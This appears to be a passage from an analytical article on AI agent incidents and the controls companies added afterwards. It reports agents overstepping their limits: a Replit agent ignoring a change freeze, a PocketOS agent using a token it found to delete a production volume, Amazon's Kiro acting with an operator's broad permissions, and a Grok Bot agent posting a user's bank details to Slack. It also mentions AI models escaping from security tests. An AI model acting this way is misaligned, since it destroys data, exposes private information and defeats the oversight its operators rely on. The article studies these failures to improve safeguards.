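Railway moved the job from the agent's instructions to its own software. *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), published in Railway's product news on 1 May, announced that customers can now also undo deletions made through the API within 48 hours. Railway delays the deletion of backups as well. Abdelwahab says that this issue can't happen again. That is fair for this exact request, as long as somebody notices in time. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday. If an agent deleted a little-used database on a Friday evening, the data could be gone by Monday morning. The delay also wouldn't help if an agent had the database's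 password and emptied the tables without deleting the volume.

Abdelwahab also recommends connecting agents through Railway's newer service, which gives them short-lived access and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab claims that this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue", but an agent can still misuse a permitted tool. The agent at PocketOS used a valid token and a permitted command.

### Emails, prices and personal accounts

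Cases outside software development are less well documented. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* retells two cases that Leeron Walter, a vice president at Teramind, described to Bloomberg without naming the companies. Teramind sells employee-monitoring software, so it benefits when companies worry about such cases.

In one incident, an employee of a large US retailer used AI to automate customer emails. Because its instructions contained a mistake, the bot emailed more than 18,000 customers in less than six hours about refunds and cancellations that weren't real. Thousands of them contacted customer service. In the other, a marketing employee at an electronics company used AI to set and publish prices. A mistake in the prompt put one of the company's main products on sale at 85% off for three hours, and more than 700 customers placed orders.

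The agents in these cases seem to have followed wrong instructions. Walter describes no control that should have stopped them, and simple rules would have limited the damage. The retailer's bot sent at least 50 messages a minute. If the software had paused it after 200 refund notices until a person had read a few, about 99% of the customers who received a notice would not have. A rule that held any discount above 50% for approval would have stopped the pricing error.

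Mint's *Personal AI agents are great* reports that Shane Mac, who runs a startup, gave one Grok Bot agent read-only access to his bank accounts and connected another to his company's Slack, a workplace chat service. He believed this kept the two separate. An employee later told him that his account balances and household bills had appeared in a team message. Mac concluded that his agent had confused two chat groups with similar names, and says the Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem.

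Read-only access prevented the agent from spending his money but did nothing to keep the information private. A control matrix that listed only payments as a risk would have marked this agent as safe.

Another user in the article, Annica Benning, shops through an agent that sends her a link to approve credit card purchases. The agent used store credit to buy a bikini that she says she never approved. By her account, the approval step applied only to cards. The wholesaler could make the same mistake if it required approval for bank transfers above €10,000 but let its agent issue credit notes of any size.

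### Comparing the repairs

| Incident | Control that should have stopped it | Why it didn't | Announced repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Instruction to freeze changes and show them first | The agent ignored it, and no software enforced it | Fixed limits: separate databases, planning-only mode; better rollback |
| Amazon's Kiro | Sign-off by two people | The agent had its operator's overly broad permissions | Human signature: peer review for production access |
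| Amazon's retail site | The engineer's own judgement | The engineer trusted bad advice | Updated guidance; reportedly more checks on critical systems |
| PocketOS | Written rules and Cursor's safeguards | The agent found a token that allowed deletion | Fixed limit: 48-hour delay on deletions through the API |

After the three deletions and outages in which an agent's actions or advice were most seriously wrong, the companies made the action impossible, made it reversible or added a person. No company announced a model-based evaluator as a repair for any incident. An evaluator might have flagged a command to delete a production volume, but a rule can recognise that command for less money.

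Railway's repair is the easiest to check because any customer can create an empty volume, delete it through the API and see whether it can be restored. Customers can test Replit's separation in a similar way. Outsiders can't test Amazon's peer review, and Amazon itself would have to plant bad requests to learn how many its reviewers catch.

A quiet period after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked, because serious incidents are rare. Suppose a company's agents cause one major deletion every two years on average. Even if the repair had no effect, the company would have about a 61% chance of going the next year without another.

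ČT24's *Banky se obávají AI agentů. I svých vlastních*, a Czech account of a Reuters report from November 2026, says that several large and mid-sized US banks have tightened their controls on AI agents because AI models escaped from security tests elsewhere. The banks have limited how long their agents can run and barred them from sensitive information and critical systems. They are also giving agents their own logins and permissions, as if the agents were employees, and preparing plans for shutting them down. In some of these tests, staff hadn't set up the isolation controls correctly, according to the head of the testing firm Irregular in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*.

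Separate permissions for agents directly address the failure at AWS, where the agent used an engineer's permissions. Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point also recommends them in ITPro's report on PocketOS, along with a separate audit trail for each agent. The banks' measures are too new for anyone to know how well they work.

Companies may also struggle to decide who should make a repair. Researchers at the Wharton School asked more than 1,000 business leaders who is responsible when AI makes a serious mistake, Entrepreneur reports. About a quarter chose the employee using the tool, another quarter chose that employee's manager, and a similar share chose the risk team. Around 10% chose the vendor. Such disagreement is awkward in a case like PocketOS, where Crane could remove the token from his developer's machine but only Railway could add a delay to its API.

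### Working controls and unnoticed failures

Incident reports don't show how often controls succeed. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, added 148 incidents from May to July 2026. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many harmful actions agents attempted and how many the controls stopped. The guardrail in the payment example blocks 30 bad payments a day, or almost 11,000 a year, none of which would make the news, although a single large payment that got through might.

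Every incident above also had a visible sign. A database disappeared, shoppers couldn't check out, or an employee recognised the boss's bank balance. An agent that set 1% of a shop's prices slightly too low could do so for months without anyone complaining. A wholesaler could likewise pay the same invoice twice and never find out that its controls had failed.

The public count also leaves out incidents that nobody discloses, such as a deletion that a company finds and reverses from a backup without telling anyone. The PocketOS and Replit cases became known because the customers posted about them, and the AWS outage because employees spoke to a newspaper. A company with more known incidents than another may therefore have worse controls, more agents or staff who are more willing to talk.

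Hindsight also makes the missing control look more obvious than it was. The API's need for a delay was easy to see after the PocketOS deletion, but Railway's customers had relied on commands that took effect at once, and a company with hundreds of such commands has to guess which ones an agent will misuse. The reports also rarely include the burden of a new control. A 48-hour delay on deletions is a small burden, while requiring a second signature on every change to 335 systems could take up a lot of engineers' time, and the public accounts don't show how many outages it would prevent.
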